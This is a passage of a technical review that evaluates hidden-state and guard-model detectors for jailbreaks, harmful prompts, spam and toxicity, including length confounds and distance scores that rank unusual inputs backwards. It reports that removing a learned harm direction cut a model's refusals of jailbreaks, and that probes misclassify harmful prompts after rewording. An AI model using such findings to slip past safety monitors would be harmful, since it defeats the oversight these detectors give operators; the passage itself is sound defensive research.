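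The comparison with the embedding classifier is also hard to interpret, because the main text places the classifier at the embedding layer, before any processing, while an appendix places it at the last layer. Logistic regression on the final hidden state is a clearer baseline, and it trails HERALD by 1.5 to 3.4 points. The path probably carries some extra information about harm, but much less than the headline comparison suggests.

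HERALD has an even smaller advantage over guard models, which are separate language models trained to classify text as safe or harmful. On WildJailbreak, it beats all four guard models only with the OLMo2-7B backbone, where it scores 98.4 and the best guard, ShieldGemma-2, scores 96.9. With the other three backbones, HERALD scores lower than both ShieldGemma-2 and Llama Guard 3 (96.4). Mohammad and Bayazıt write that HERALD beats all four guard models with every backbone, but their own results contradict this.

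The overall comparison has a similar problem. The paper reports an average of 87.8 for Llama Guard 3, below HERALD's best result of 89.3, but the eight scores listed for Llama Guard 3 average 90.3. Unless one of those scores is a misprint, Llama Guard 3, which uses only the text, is the strongest detector in the comparison.

HERALD may also do well on WildJailbreak partly because the benchmark and HERALD's training set draw on the same collection of chat logs. Mohammad and Bayazıt checked this with 412 prompts that differed most from the training data in wording and style of attack. With OLMo2-7B, HERALD scored 95.7 and Llama Guard 3 scored 94.8. That is a lead of 0.9 points, although Mohammad and Bayazıt give it in the text as 2.5 to 3.

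### Does the rising path reveal hidden intent?

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, jailbreaks cross the onset threshold at layer 7.4 on average, while direct harmful requests cross it at layer 14.2. Mohammad and Bayazıt explain HERALD's results on jailbreaks by arguing that these prompts hide their intent at first and that the model detects it gradually, which would be good evidence for the processing half of the two-pathway hypothesis. But if detecting hidden intent took more layers, the direct requests should cross first. A simpler explanation is that many jailbreaks have a recognisable format that early layers already represent.

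One control experiment strengthens this worry. Replacing the learned harm directions with random ones lowered the average F1 by only about nine points, to between 77 and 80. Random directions contain no information about harm, so the harmful and safe prompts must differ in ways that show up along almost any direction. They may differ in length, format or subject.

The learned harm direction affects how the model behaves and is more than a by-product of the classifier. The researchers took 200 jailbreaks that Llama-3.1-8B would normally refuse and removed the direction from the hidden state at the layer where the projection rose fastest. Refusals fell from 94.5% to 61.0%. Removing it at layer 4 lowered them only to 89.0%. However, a model can also refuse a prompt because of its format.

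On XSTest, which includes harmless requests with alarming words, HERALD scores 90.8 to 95.8, about 3 to 4 points above the embedding classifier. It wrongly flags 2.9% to 6.1% of the everyday instructions in Alpaca, depending on the model.

All of these results depend on labelled harmful prompts. HERALD needs them both to find the directions and to train the classifier, so the airline can't build it for a new kind of fraud, just as it can't build the oracle classifier. HERALD's accuracy doesn't show that a detector trained only on normal messages would flag a harmful prompt's path as unusual. Saghir's trajectory radius was tested on that harder problem, and its AUROCs are not comparable with HERALD's F1 scores.

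### Sentinel: a probe at every layer

In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues also use labels at many depths, but their detector, Sentinel, relies less on the shape of the path. They train a small neural probe on the last token's hidden state at each layer, drop layers whose probes are redundant, and combine the remaining probes with logistic regression.

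Individual probes on intermediate layers reached up to 99% accuracy. Sentinel kept its accuracy above 94% under adversarial attack, while the baselines' accuracy dropped by 32%. It also outperformed Llama Guard 3 on varied harmful prompts across seven open models, and missed half as many harmful prompts as a check on whether the model refused to answer.

Liu, He and colleagues argue more broadly from this that many jailbreaks succeed even though the model's middle layers carry a signal of harm, because later layers weaken or override it. If so, a detector that reads only the endpoint embedding could miss a signal that was easy to find in the middle layers. This supports looking inside the model, but reading one good middle layer would be enough to get the benefit. Because Sentinel combines verdicts from several layers without measuring the changes between them, it is closer to a set of embedding-based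 detectors than to a processing-based one.

The probes may also be detecting something other than intent. Liu, He and colleagues caution that a successful probe shows only that harmful and benign prompts are separable at that layer. One of their examples pairs a question about making illegal drugs with one about grilling salmon, which a probe could tell apart from the nouns alone.

### Did the probes learn intent or phrasing?

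In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones using the last token's final-layer hidden state in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from one of two collections of dangerous questions. The probes correctly classified at least 98.8% of held-out prompts from the same collections.

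The probes mostly failed on other collections, flagging between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench. A badly placed threshold can't explain all of these misses. One probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged about 10% of the harmless instructions in Dolly but none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. It scored those harmless instructions as more harmful than every HarmBench prompt, and moving the threshold would not change that. Using a larger model or probing a different layer did not reliably help either. In three of the models, probes on the first, middle and last layers each caught less than half of the AdvBench prompts.

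Wang, Wei and colleagues then tested what the probes had learned. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts to make the content harmless while keeping the sentence structure. For example, a request for instructions to make a weapon could become one for instructions to make bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites, the probes classified 83% to 100% as harmless. For the first rewrite, the researchers had told GPT-4o to choose replacement words that resembled the originals, so some of the resulting sentences may have been odd. Even so, the improvement after paraphrasing is strong evidence that the probes relied on phrasing.

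The probes also relied on alarming words. They raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest. A simple classifier that used counts of words and short phrases, with no access to the model's hidden states, did nearly as well as the probes on the original collections, usually with more than 95% accuracy.

The language models themselves did much better when the researchers simply asked them whether a prompt was safe. Three models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. Like RoBERTa with its implausible sentences, these models had information that a simple score on the hidden states missed. (The researchers report no such test on the harmless rewrites, which would have been harder.)

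HERALD doesn't necessarily share these failures. When Mohammad and Bayazıt trained it only on Aegis, another safety dataset, it still scored 84.9 to 88.6 on HarmBench and 83.8 to 87.3 on XSTest. Those scores are lower than with WildGuardMix, by about 9 to 13 points on HarmBench and about 9 to 11 points on XSTest, but HERALD beat the embedding classifier by about 6 to 8 points on HarmBench.

The training data may matter more than the choice of signal. When trained on WildGuardMix, the ordinary embedding classifier scores 87.9 to 91.8 on XSTest, which it could not do if it flagged 40% of the safe prompts. Training on one narrow pair of datasets can lead a probe to learn how those datasets differ. Mohammad and Bayazıt did not test HERALD on harmless rewrites with the original phrasing, so it is unclear how much of its remaining advantage comes from intent.

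### Watching the reply as well as the request

A detector can also monitor the model's hidden states while the model answers. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the hidden states for jailbreak prompts often sit among those for benign prompts, but move towards a harmful region as the model generates its reply. Even if an attacker softens the wording of a request, a useful answer still has to include the harmful steps.

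The "trajectory" in TrajGuard's name runs from one generated token to the next. It is therefore different from the trajectory in HERALD or Saghir's work, which runs from the first layer to the last. TrajGuard fits one region to benign instructions and another to malicious ones at each of eight selected layers. If $d_B$ and $d_M$ are a new token's squared Mahalanobis distances from the centres of the two regions, its risk at that layer is

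$$r=d_B-d_M.$$

TrajGuard calculates each token's risk as its distance from the benign centre minus its distance from the malicious one. A token with distances of 4 and 9 has a risk of −5, and a later token with distances of 10 and 6 has a risk of 4. TrajGuard smooths these values over the last eight tokens, averages them across layers and adds the result to a running average. If that average stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, TrajGuard pauses generation, and the model checks whether the prompt and partial reply are safe. If it finds them safe, the running average resets and the reply continues.

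When the warning comes depends on the model. In the average jailbreak, Llama-2-7B generated more than 37 tokens before its hidden states crossed the threshold, while Vicuna-7B's crossed it almost immediately. A service that streams the model's output may therefore show the user part of a harmful answer before the warning comes.

Liu, Liu and colleagues report an average defence rate of 95% against 12 kinds of jailbreak on four models, with false positives below 1.5%. Their harmless test prompts included 250 from XSTest, which use alarming vocabulary. The defence rate describes the whole system, including the language model's final judgement, and probably also counts attacks that the model would have refused without the defence. It doesn't measure how well the hidden states alone rank harmful replies.

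The TrajGuard paper calls its method "training-free" because it doesn't train the language model or a separate safety model. The method still needs labelled examples of harm, because it uses 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions to fit the two regions. An airline could fit the benign region from its own logs, but it would need examples of fraud to fit the malicious one.

The model's reply can reveal a request for something dangerous because the dangerous content has to appear in the reply. This doesn't work for refund fraud. If someone asks how to move his mother's airline refund to another card, the model's explanation will be the same whether he is an honest son or a thief. The airline needs to know whether the mother agreed, and neither the request nor the reply contains that information.

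## How much apparent detection is only a difference in text length?

A program that only counts tokens can look like a good jailbreak detector. In the first version of Saghir's preprint, scoring each text by its token count, without a language model, gave an AUROC of 0.874 on jailbreaks and 0.919 on spam. The average jailbreak is 3.2 times as long as a normal prompt, and the average spam message is about 2.4 times as long as an ordinary text message.

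A program that only measured length would be of little use to the airline. It would flag a bereaved customer who needs four paragraphs to explain a cancelled trip and pass the thief who wrote two sentences. An attacker can also easily make a message longer or shorter. Developers can easily build a measure of length by accident, so when a more elaborate detector scores 0.9 on the same data, its developer needs to know how much of that score comes from length.

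### How attention statistics come to track length

Attention entropy measures how widely a token spreads its attention. If the token at position $t$ gives weights $a_1,\dots,a_t$ to itself and the tokens before it, the entropy is

$$H_t=-\sum_{i=1}^{t}a_i\log a_i.$$

Attention entropy is 0 when all the weight falls on one token. It is highest when every token gets the same weight, where it equals $\log t$ for $t$ tokens, or about 3.0 for 20 tokens and 5.3 for 200. If a detector averages entropy over a whole text, the highest possible average also grows with length, from about 2.1 for 20 tokens to 4.3 for 200.

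In Saghir's data, attention entropy rises with text length, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 on the four main tasks. A longer text raises the maximum possible entropy but doesn't guarantee higher entropy, because a model could still put nearly all its attention on one token.

A correlation with length can also come from the data alone. The share of exclamation marks in a text can take the same range of values at every length, but it will correlate with length in a collection where the adverts are long and the chat is short. Saghir's first version separates "structural" dependence, where the calculation changes with length, from "statistical" dependence, where the calculation stays fixed and any correlation comes from the sample.

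Dividing entropy by its maximum, the usual way to normalise it, gives it the same range at every length but may not remove all of its dependence on length. Saghir's normalised entropy still has a correlation with length of 0.60 on ToxicChat and 0.69 on jailbreaks, though only 0.38 on spam and 0.15 on hate speech.

The next table shows the average token counts and the AUROC of average attention entropy at one layer of Qwen3-0.6B, before any control for length.

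| Task | Tokens, normal | Tokens, OOD | Entropy AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 103 | 331 | 0.87 |
| Spam | 21 | 51 | 0.83 |
| ToxicChat | 32 | 83 | 0.68 |
| HateSpeech | 27 | 28 | 0.57 |

Hate speech is a natural control for text length. Entropy correlates closely with length there too, but hateful tweets are about as long as ordinary ones, so the correlation barely helps the detector tell them apart.

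### Comparing texts of similar length

To control for length, Saghir sorts the texts into ranges of token count and keeps equal numbers of ID and OOD texts from each range that contains both. Here is an invented example with three ranges:

| Tokens | Normal texts | OOD texts | Kept from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 21–40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 41–60 | 10 | 60 | 10 |

Before matching, a detector that uses only a text's length range has an AUROC of 0.87. After matching, 55 texts remain in each group, and both groups have the same number of texts in each length range, so the same detector has an AUROC of 0.5. Matching only removes texts from the comparison, so the scores of the remaining texts don't change.

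The AUROC is then computed on all the remaining texts. Because texts within a range are chosen at random, Saghir's revision repeats the draw with several fixed seeds and averages the results. It also checks the procedure on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, where token count alone gives an AUROC close to 0.5 after matching.

### Which scores survive matching?

The revision applies this test to the trajectory radius and to adaptations of three published methods. CED-1C adapts CED's embedding distances, Input-D²H adapts the dispersion and drift of D²HScore, and Input-TV adapts the volatility score of Wang and colleagues. Each cell gives the AUROC before and after matching. The direction of every score was fixed in advance.

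| Score | Spam | Jailbreak | ToxicChat | HateSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-D²H | 0.919 → 0.530 | 0.836 → 0.455 | 0.678 → 0.504 | 0.551 → 0.514 |
| CED-1C | 0.890 → 0.828 | 0.839 → 0.626 | 0.566 → 0.520 | 0.561 → 0.573 |
| Input-TV | 0.528 → 0.805 | 0.300 → 0.533 | 0.311 → 0.411 | 0.395 → 0.415 |
| Trajectory radius | 0.828 → 0.848 | 0.765 → 0.850 | 0.419 → 0.420 | 0.379 → 0.395 |

After matching for length, Input-D²H's average falls from 0.746, the best of the four scores, to 0.501, the worst. Before matching, it scored 0.919 on spam, the same as counting tokens. On hate speech, where the two groups already have similar lengths, no score changes by more than 0.04, as expected from a fair length control.

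Input-D²H may have fallen because Qwen3-0.6B produces a handful of enormous hidden states. Suppose one token's hidden state is 100 units away from all the others, which share a single point. The average distance from the centre is then 9.5 in a text of 20 tokens, but only 3.9 in a text of 50. Input-D²H treats low dispersion as unusual, so the longer text gets the higher score regardless of its content.

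Input-TV improves on all four tasks, and most of all on spam, so length had been hiding a signal there. Averaging may be the cause. If tokens varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, an average over 21 tokens would typically miss its expected value by 0.22, and an average over 51 tokens by 0.14. Short normal messages would then tend to look more erratic than long spam. (Real tokens aren't independent, so the actual effect could be smaller or larger.)

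CED-1C keeps most of its signal on spam but loses most of it on jailbreaks. The first version of the preprint treated CED as an attention-based method and reported that its average fell to 0.491 after matching. That drop was one of the main supports for the paper's original central claim, that several recent attention-based detectors mostly measure length. The published CED compares embeddings. The revision corrects the error with an adaptation that also compares embeddings and averages 0.637 after matching, slightly above the trajectory radius at 0.628.

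These results don't test the original systems, because D²HScore and TV-Score examine a model's answers, not its input. Input-D²H's AUROC of 0.530 on spam is a reason not to use it as a spam detector, but it is weak evidence about whether D²HScore can detect hallucinations.

A released safety model may have a similar weakness. In the first version, Saghir also tested the confidence scores of WildGuard, an open model that classifies prompts and replies as safe or harmful. The scores' AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.54 after matching. The test measures how the scores rank texts, and Saghir cautions that it doesn't measure the accuracy of WildGuard's yes-or-no decisions.

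### Do trajectory features escape length?

Saghir's first version described the trajectory score as "length-invariant". The argument starts from the fact that a model has the same number of layers for every text, so a score built from one number per layer has a fixed size. Saghir then limits how far one extra token can move such a number. If $B$ is the length of the largest hidden state, $T$ the number of tokens and $K$ the greatest rate at which the feature can change with its inputs, the change is at most

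$$\frac{4KB}{T+1}.$$

The limit is correct but too loose to be useful. With $K=1$, $T=100$ and the largest hidden state measured in Qwen3-0.6B (about 6,746), it allows a change of 267, while a cosine similarity can never change by more than 2. The limit also covers only one extra token, but the average jailbreak has 228 more tokens than the average normal prompt. The first version's separate argument for cosine features covers only the last token, not the averages over tokens that the radius uses.

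Saghir acknowledges that the limit is conservative and bases the practical claim on measured correlations. In one test, kept in the revision, Saghir cuts normal texts to 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens and recomputes their features. Two features, the average and standard deviation of attention's share of the update, correlate with length at 0.63 and 0.71. The search that produced the final nine features dropped both but kept the attention shift, a third feature built from the same share.

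The full trajectory radius is less correlated with text length, at 0.22 in the first version. It could still depend on length, because a correlation measures only a straight-line trend. The radius grows when a feature is too high or too low, so very short and very long texts could both score high while the correlation stays near zero.

The matched results are better evidence. Matching barely changes the radius's AUROC on ToxicChat, hate speech and spam, and it raises the AUROC on jailbreaks by 0.085. Differences in length therefore don't explain the radius's good results on jailbreaks and spam. (Nor do they explain its scores below 0.5 on ToxicChat and hate speech, which survive matching.)

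This isn't true of all processing-based signals. When Saghir joined the hidden states from all layers and compressed them to 100 numbers, the resulting distance had an average correlation of 0.47 with length. Embedding-based signals have the same problem. The k-NN distance at layer 0 scored 0.759 on jailbreaks before matching and 0.389 after. A developer who saw only the first figure would have thought that jailbreaks stood out before the model did any processing.

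### What matching cannot show

Matching texts by length changes which texts are in the test. In the trajectory analysis, it keeps only 30% of the valid spam data. The typical spam message is longer than most ordinary messages, so many long spam messages and short ordinary ones drop out. The remaining messages have lengths found in both groups and may be atypical of their own group. The radius's AUROC of 0.848 on spam was measured on these messages and may not hold for the whole stream.

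The texts that remain after matching can also differ between rows of the results table, because Saghir matches each method separately on the inputs it can score. The trajectory radius leaves out texts shorter than six tokens, while the other methods keep them. Small gaps between rows are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Some difference in length can also remain within a matched range. A range of 21 to 40 tokens might contain normal texts of about 25 tokens and OOD texts of about 35. Narrower ranges reduce this problem but leave fewer texts with a match.

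Matching can err in the other direction and hide a real signal. The AUROC covers all remaining texts together, so most of its comparisons pair texts from different length ranges. Suppose there are ten equally full ranges, and that a score ranks every OOD text above every normal text within the same range but always gives longer ranges higher scores. One pair in ten comes from the same range, and the score gets all of those right. It gets half of the other pairs right, because length decides them. The AUROC is

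$$\tfrac{1}{10}\times 1+\tfrac{9}{10}\times\tfrac{1}{2}=0.55,$$

although the score is perfect at any given length. So Input-D²H's 0.530 on spam doesn't prove that dispersion and drift carry no information about spam. It shows that the score as defined fails when the groups have similar lengths. A developer could try to recover a buried signal by comparing each message only with normal messages of about the same length, which requires no labelled OOD texts, though it does require a larger reference.

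Reporting a separate AUROC for each length range avoids this dilution. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this for the Latent Critic, a detector that distinguishes grounded outputs from hallucinated ones. Its AUROC is between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four quarters of the length distribution, so a difference between short and long outputs can't be the main source of its performance. Length could still confound the results within a quarter, although the paper says they prove that it doesn't. The top quarter runs from 174 to 854 characters, so outputs within it can differ greatly in length. In the longest tenth, which has only 31 outputs, the AUROC is 0.865 ± 0.080.

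Matching also can't show what would happen if the same message were longer. That would require several versions of each message with the same meaning but different lengths. Saghir's truncation test comes closer, but shortening a message removes some of its content as well as tokens.

### Length bias in hallucination research

Independent work on generated answers shows that length can change which detector appears best. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) studied eight methods for estimating how uncertain a model is about its answer, using four models and four question-answering datasets. Testing these methods requires labelling each answer as right or wrong, and researchers often do this with a formula that compares the answer with a reference.

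Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". ROUGE-L F1, a common measure of word overlap, combines the share of the answer's words that match (1/6) with the share of the reference's words that match (1), giving 0.29. Several studies use a cut-off of 0.5, which would mark this correct answer wrong because it is a full sentence.

Some uncertainty scores also favour short answers. One uses the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 20-token answer 0.12. A long correct answer therefore gets a high uncertainty score, and the formula also marks it wrong, so the test counts it as a detected error.

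Random labelling errors would do less damage. Let $A$ be the true AUROC, $p$ the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $q$ the share marked wrong that really are wrong. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, the analysis by Santilli and colleagues simplifies to

$$A_{\text{measured}}=0.5+(A-0.5)(p+q-1).$$

With $p=q=0.9$, a true AUROC of 0.8 becomes 0.74 and a true AUROC of 0.7 becomes 0.66. Both move towards 0.5, but the better method still has the higher AUROC. When the labelling errors and the score both depend on length, the shift differs between methods, and a worse method can have the highest measured AUROC.

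The experiments support this. Counting an answer's tokens or characters competed with the uncertainty methods when the labels were based on word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when a language model judged the answers. The judge's labels also agreed better with human ratings of 450 answers than those from most of the overlap and embedding formulas.

Saghir's data has a different fault, because spam in that collection really is longer and was not mislabelled for its length. Both cases give developers the same reason to include a token count among the baselines. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) did this for hallucination detection and found that simple length statistics often matched or beat more sophisticated methods.

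Length can also be a legitimate signal. *HalluCXR* (2026) studied models that describe chest X-rays, where a longer description contains more claims that can be wrong. Length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.843, and adding the system's confidence, question type and case category raised it only to 0.858. An operator with similar data could reasonably send the longest descriptions to a radiologist first.

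However, the hallucination rate did not rise steadily with length. Hallucinations appeared in 59% of the shortest fifth of descriptions, 35% of the second-shortest fifth, and 97% of the longest fifth. The paper attributes the 59% to the short outputs of one system, BiomedCLIP, so trusting short descriptions would have failed for that system.

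## Why can a distance score rank unusual inputs backwards?

After length matching, Saghir's trajectory radius has an AUROC of about 0.4 on ToxicChat and hate speech, so it tends to rank harmful messages as more normal than harmless ones. This was not visible in the first version of the preprint, which reported each task in whichever direction gave the higher score.

### How 0.721 became 0.628

One table in the first version listed the radius's average of 0.721 as unsupervised, with "no OOD labels", even though choosing the better direction for each task requires such labels. The revision always treats a larger radius as more unusual:

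| Task | Better direction for each task | Larger radius always more unusual |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.580 | 0.420 |
| Jailbreak | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| HateSpeech | 0.605 | 0.395 |
| Spam | 0.848 | 0.848 |
| Average | 0.721 | 0.628 |

Jailbreaks and spam keep their AUROC because a larger radius was already the better direction for them.

Choosing the better direction also makes an uninformative score look better than chance. With 86 texts in each group, as in the matched jailbreak data, flipping every AUROC below 0.5 raises such a score's average from 0.5 to about 0.535. The first version's results for four other small models are consistent with this flipping, since none of their 16 AUROCs is below 0.5.

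### A farther centre with smaller distances

Saghir found that on all four tasks, the average OOD text lies farther from the reference mean than the average ID test text does. The small radii of toxic messages therefore can't be explained by their sitting near the middle of the normal ones. In the ToxicChat and hate-speech tasks, the harmful messages are less spread out than the harmless ones because they resemble one another more.

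A distance score can reverse the ranking of ID and OOD texts even when the two groups have clearly different centres. In a small example, four ID texts lie on a line at −2, −1, 1 and 2, and four OOD texts lie at 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2. The ID texts are centred at 0, which is the reference mean, and the OOD texts are centred at 1. Each text's score is its distance from 0, so the ID scores are 2, 1, 1 and 2, and the OOD scores are 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2. The OOD text has the higher score in only four of the 16 pairs (1.1 and 1.2 each exceed the two scores of 1), so the AUROC is 0.25.

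Something similar could happen to the airline if a group of refund scammers used one script. Their messages would all be unusual in the same mild way. Honest customers write anything from three words to a long, angry complaint, so many of their messages would be farther from the average than any scripted one.

The mean squared distance of a group splits exactly into a part for its centre and a part for its spread. Let $\mu$ be the reference mean, $\nu$ the group's centre, $C$ the group's covariance, and $P$ the inverse covariance matrix that the radius uses. For a text with features $Z$, write

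$$Z-\mu=(\nu-\mu)+(Z-\nu).$$

Putting this sum into the squared distance $(Z-\mu)^\top P(Z-\mu)$ gives a term for each part and a cross term, $2(\nu-\mu)^\top P(Z-\nu)$. The cross term averages to zero because the deviations from a group's own centre average to zero. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-\mu)^\top P(Z-\mu)\big]=\underbrace{(\nu-\mu)^\top P(\nu-\mu)}_{\text{centre displacement}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{tr}(PC)}_{\text{within-group spread}}.$$

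Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature and $P=1$, the second term is the group's variance. In the example, the ID texts have a displacement of 0 and a spread of 2.5, for a mean squared distance of 2.5. The OOD texts have a displacement of 1 but a spread of 0.025, for a mean squared distance of 1.025. The identity holds for groups of any shape, not only bell curves.

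A group's mean squared radius is an average, while AUROC depends on how individual texts compare, so the first doesn't determine the second. Saghir checked how the two were related on the development and held-out data for all four tasks. In all eight cases, AUROC was above 0.5 when the OOD group had the larger mean squared radius and below 0.5 when it had the smaller one. This pattern is empirical and could fail on other data.

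### What the distance throws away

To test whether the nine features carried any information about hate speech, Saghir gave them to a logistic classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the features using weights learned from labelled examples. The classifier was trained on length-matched development texts from both ToxicChat and hate speech. On held-out hate-speech data, it reached an AUROC of 0.644, compared with 0.444 for the radius on the same texts.

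The line example has the same property. A classifier that uses each text's position instead of its distance from 0, and treats larger positions as more likely to be OOD, ranks 10 of the 16 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.625. The sign of the position separates the OOD texts from the ID texts at −2 and −1, but the distance discards it.

Saghir also trained a flexible curve on labeled examples, with the radius as its only input. Such a curve can learn that small radii indicate unusual inputs, or that only radii in a middle range do. The table also includes the AUROC from reversing the radius, so that smaller radii rank as more unusual.

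| Score on held-out texts | Uses OOD labels | ToxicChat | HateSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | No | 0.457 | 0.444 |
| Radius, reversed | To choose the direction | 0.543 | 0.556 |
| Flexible curve on the radius | Yes | 0.537 | 0.547 |
| Linear classifier on nine features | Yes | 0.656 | 0.644 |

The curve does no better than simply reversing the score, so the wrong direction is only part of the problem, and apparently the smaller part. Reducing nine numbers to one distance loses most of the useful information, and no later processing of that distance can recover it.

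Comparing the classifier with the radius isn't fair, because only the classifier was trained on labelled hate speech. It's also unclear whether the classifier learned much about toxicity in general. On comments from a new source, its AUROC was 0.555 (95% interval 0.497 to 0.582), and its advantage over the curve was 0.031 (interval −0.030 to 0.078). Its weights may partly reflect how the original collections were written.

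### Does the reversal survive other choices and other data?

The nine features came from a search that used labels from all four tasks, so the search itself could have produced the reversal. To check this, Saghir repeated the whole elimination four times, each time leaving one task out and then testing on it with the direction fixed. All four tasks stayed on the same side of 0.5:

| Task left out of the search | AUROC | 95% interval |
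|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.430 | 0.378–0.498 |
| Jailbreak | 0.777 | 0.701–0.838 |
| HateSpeech | 0.431 | 0.382–0.478 |
| Spam | 0.818 | 0.755–0.884 |

These average 0.614, only slightly below the corrected 0.628. Choosing features on the test tasks therefore inflated the corrected average far less than choosing directions inflated the original one. The check is incomplete because the 21 candidate features were designed with these four tasks in mind.

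The choice of language model matters little. Across five models from four families, with 360 million to 4 billion parameters, 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task fall on the same side of 0.5 as before. The exception is ToxicChat on SmolLM2, which is at chance. This rules out a quirk of Qwen3-0.6B as the explanation, but the five tests aren't independent replications because they all use the same four collections.

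Results are weaker on held-out texts from those collections. All four tasks stay on the same side of 0.5, but the intervals for ToxicChat and jailbreaks include 0.5. Treating the covariance matrix differently can move the held-out jailbreak result below 0.5, while ToxicChat and hate speech stay below 0.5 under every treatment Saghir tried.

New sources provide a harder test. For one of them, Civil Comments, Saghir treated comments with a toxicity rating of at most 0.10 as normal and those rated at least 0.80 as OOD. A first study on validation data, with the method already frozen, was inconclusive. Saghir then wrote a separate protocol that fixed the features, the direction, the reference texts and the number of texts to evaluate, and only afterwards extracted features from the official test set. The matched AUROC was 0.467, with an interval from 0.448 to 0.487.

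This was a second attempt, which makes a chance finding more likely, but Saghir reports both stages and doesn't pool them. The AUROC also stayed below 0.5 with different length ranges and with refitted references. The effect is small, however. With length matching, a toxic comment outranks a harmless one in about 47% of pairs instead of 50%. Without it, the AUROC is 0.496, which is practically chance. A moderator using the radius on Civil Comments would mostly find that it doesn't help separate toxic comments from harmless ones.

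The reversal is larger for irony, which is unrelated to toxicity. Ironic tweets often use the same words as sincere ones. Saghir froze this test too before extracting the official test inputs, and used non-ironic tweets as the reference. On 310 tweets of each kind, the radius had a matched AUROC of 0.435 (interval 0.396 to 0.474), while a linear classifier trained on labelled tweets from the same source reached 0.614 (0.579 to 0.660). The ironic tweets again had a farther centre and a tighter spread. A distance to the ten nearest reference texts, also specified in advance, ranked the tweets backwards as well, so the problem isn't limited to distances from a mean.

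Distance scores don't always rank unusual inputs backwards. Saghir collected every earlier experiment that had saved results and met a fixed set of criteria, which gave eleven evaluations. One overlapped with the jailbreak data. Of the other ten, five were above chance and five were inconclusive, and none showed a significant reversal. An operator therefore can't assume that the radius needs flipping, and there is no obvious way to tell from the nine features when it will.

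### Changing the spread while the centre stays put

The decomposition suggests that a tight spread causes the low scores, but the groups may differ in other ways too. Saghir tested the explanation by moving the OOD texts' points in feature space. Each point moved directly away from its own group's centre, or towards it, by the same factor $\alpha$:

$$Z'=\nu_{\text{OOD}}+\alpha\,(Z-\nu_{\text{OOD}}).$$

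The centre stays where it was, and so do all the ID points. Because spread grows with the square of $\alpha$, the factor that gives the two groups equal spread is

$$\alpha_{\text{eq}}=\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{tr}(PC_{\text{ID}})}{\operatorname{tr}(PC_{\text{OOD}})}}.$$

In the line example, the spreads are 2.5 and 0.025, so $\alpha_{\text{eq}}=10$. The OOD texts move from 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 to −1, 0, 2 and 3. Their distances from the reference mean become 1, 0, 2 and 3, and the AUROC rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

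The AUROCs below come from the held-out texts and the Civil Comments test set:

| Task | Original AUROC | With equal spread | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.457 | 0.572 | +0.115 (0.036 to 0.208) |
| HateSpeech | 0.444 | 0.545 | +0.101 (0.029 to 0.143) |
| Spam | 0.742 | 0.636 | −0.106 (−0.140 to −0.046) |
| Civil Comments | 0.467 | 0.488 | +0.021 (−0.011 to 0.054) |

Hateful tweets are more tightly grouped than ordinary ones, so equalising pushes them outwards and many of them overtake ordinary tweets in the ranking. Spam is the other way round. Its messages vary more than normal texts do, and this extra variety had been helping the detector, because widely scattered points tend to be far from the reference. Equalising pulls them inwards and loses part of a useful signal. (The change for jailbreaks was inconclusive.)

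This is fairly strong evidence that spread affects the rankings, since nothing else about the points changed. Saghir chose the procedure after seeing the original AUROCs but before computing the new ones. But equal spread doesn't produce a good detector of hate speech, because the interval around 0.545 still includes chance.

On Civil Comments, equalising made the toxic comments' mean squared radius larger than that of the harmless ones, yet the AUROC stayed below 0.5. A few very distant texts can raise a group's average without improving the ranking of the rest, as the line example shows. After the change, the OOD texts have a mean squared distance of 3.5 and the ID texts 2.5, but the AUROC is only 0.5. The OOD text at 3 contributes 9 of the 14 units in the OOD total but appears in only four of the 16 OOD-ID pairs that AUROC compares.

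The airline couldn't use this procedure to repair a detector, because it would have to know which messages were fraudulent before it could expand them around their centre. The moved points may also not match any text a person could write, so the experiment doesn't show why hateful tweets have similar trajectories.

### Can a reversed score be repaired?

One fix is to choose the direction with a small set of labelled examples. When Saghir did this on validation data, the mean AUROC rose from 0.575 to 0.625. Flipping ToxicChat and hate speech in the held-out results would account for the whole gain. But this makes the method semi-supervised, and the direction is right only for the kind of input in the validation set. If the airline flipped the radius to catch scripted fraud and then received spam that behaved like Saghir's, the flipped radius would have an AUROC of 0.258 on the spam. An airline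 with enough labelled fraud to choose a direction could also use those labels to train a classifier on the nine features. Such a classifier did better than the flipped radius on both of the reversed tasks.

One fix that needs no labels is to score a text by how common its radius is among normal texts, instead of by how large the radius is. This flags texts with unusually small radii as well as those with unusually large ones. DoSE (Morningstar et al., 2021) applies this idea to statistics computed by a model, and T3 does something similar with its neighbourhood counts.

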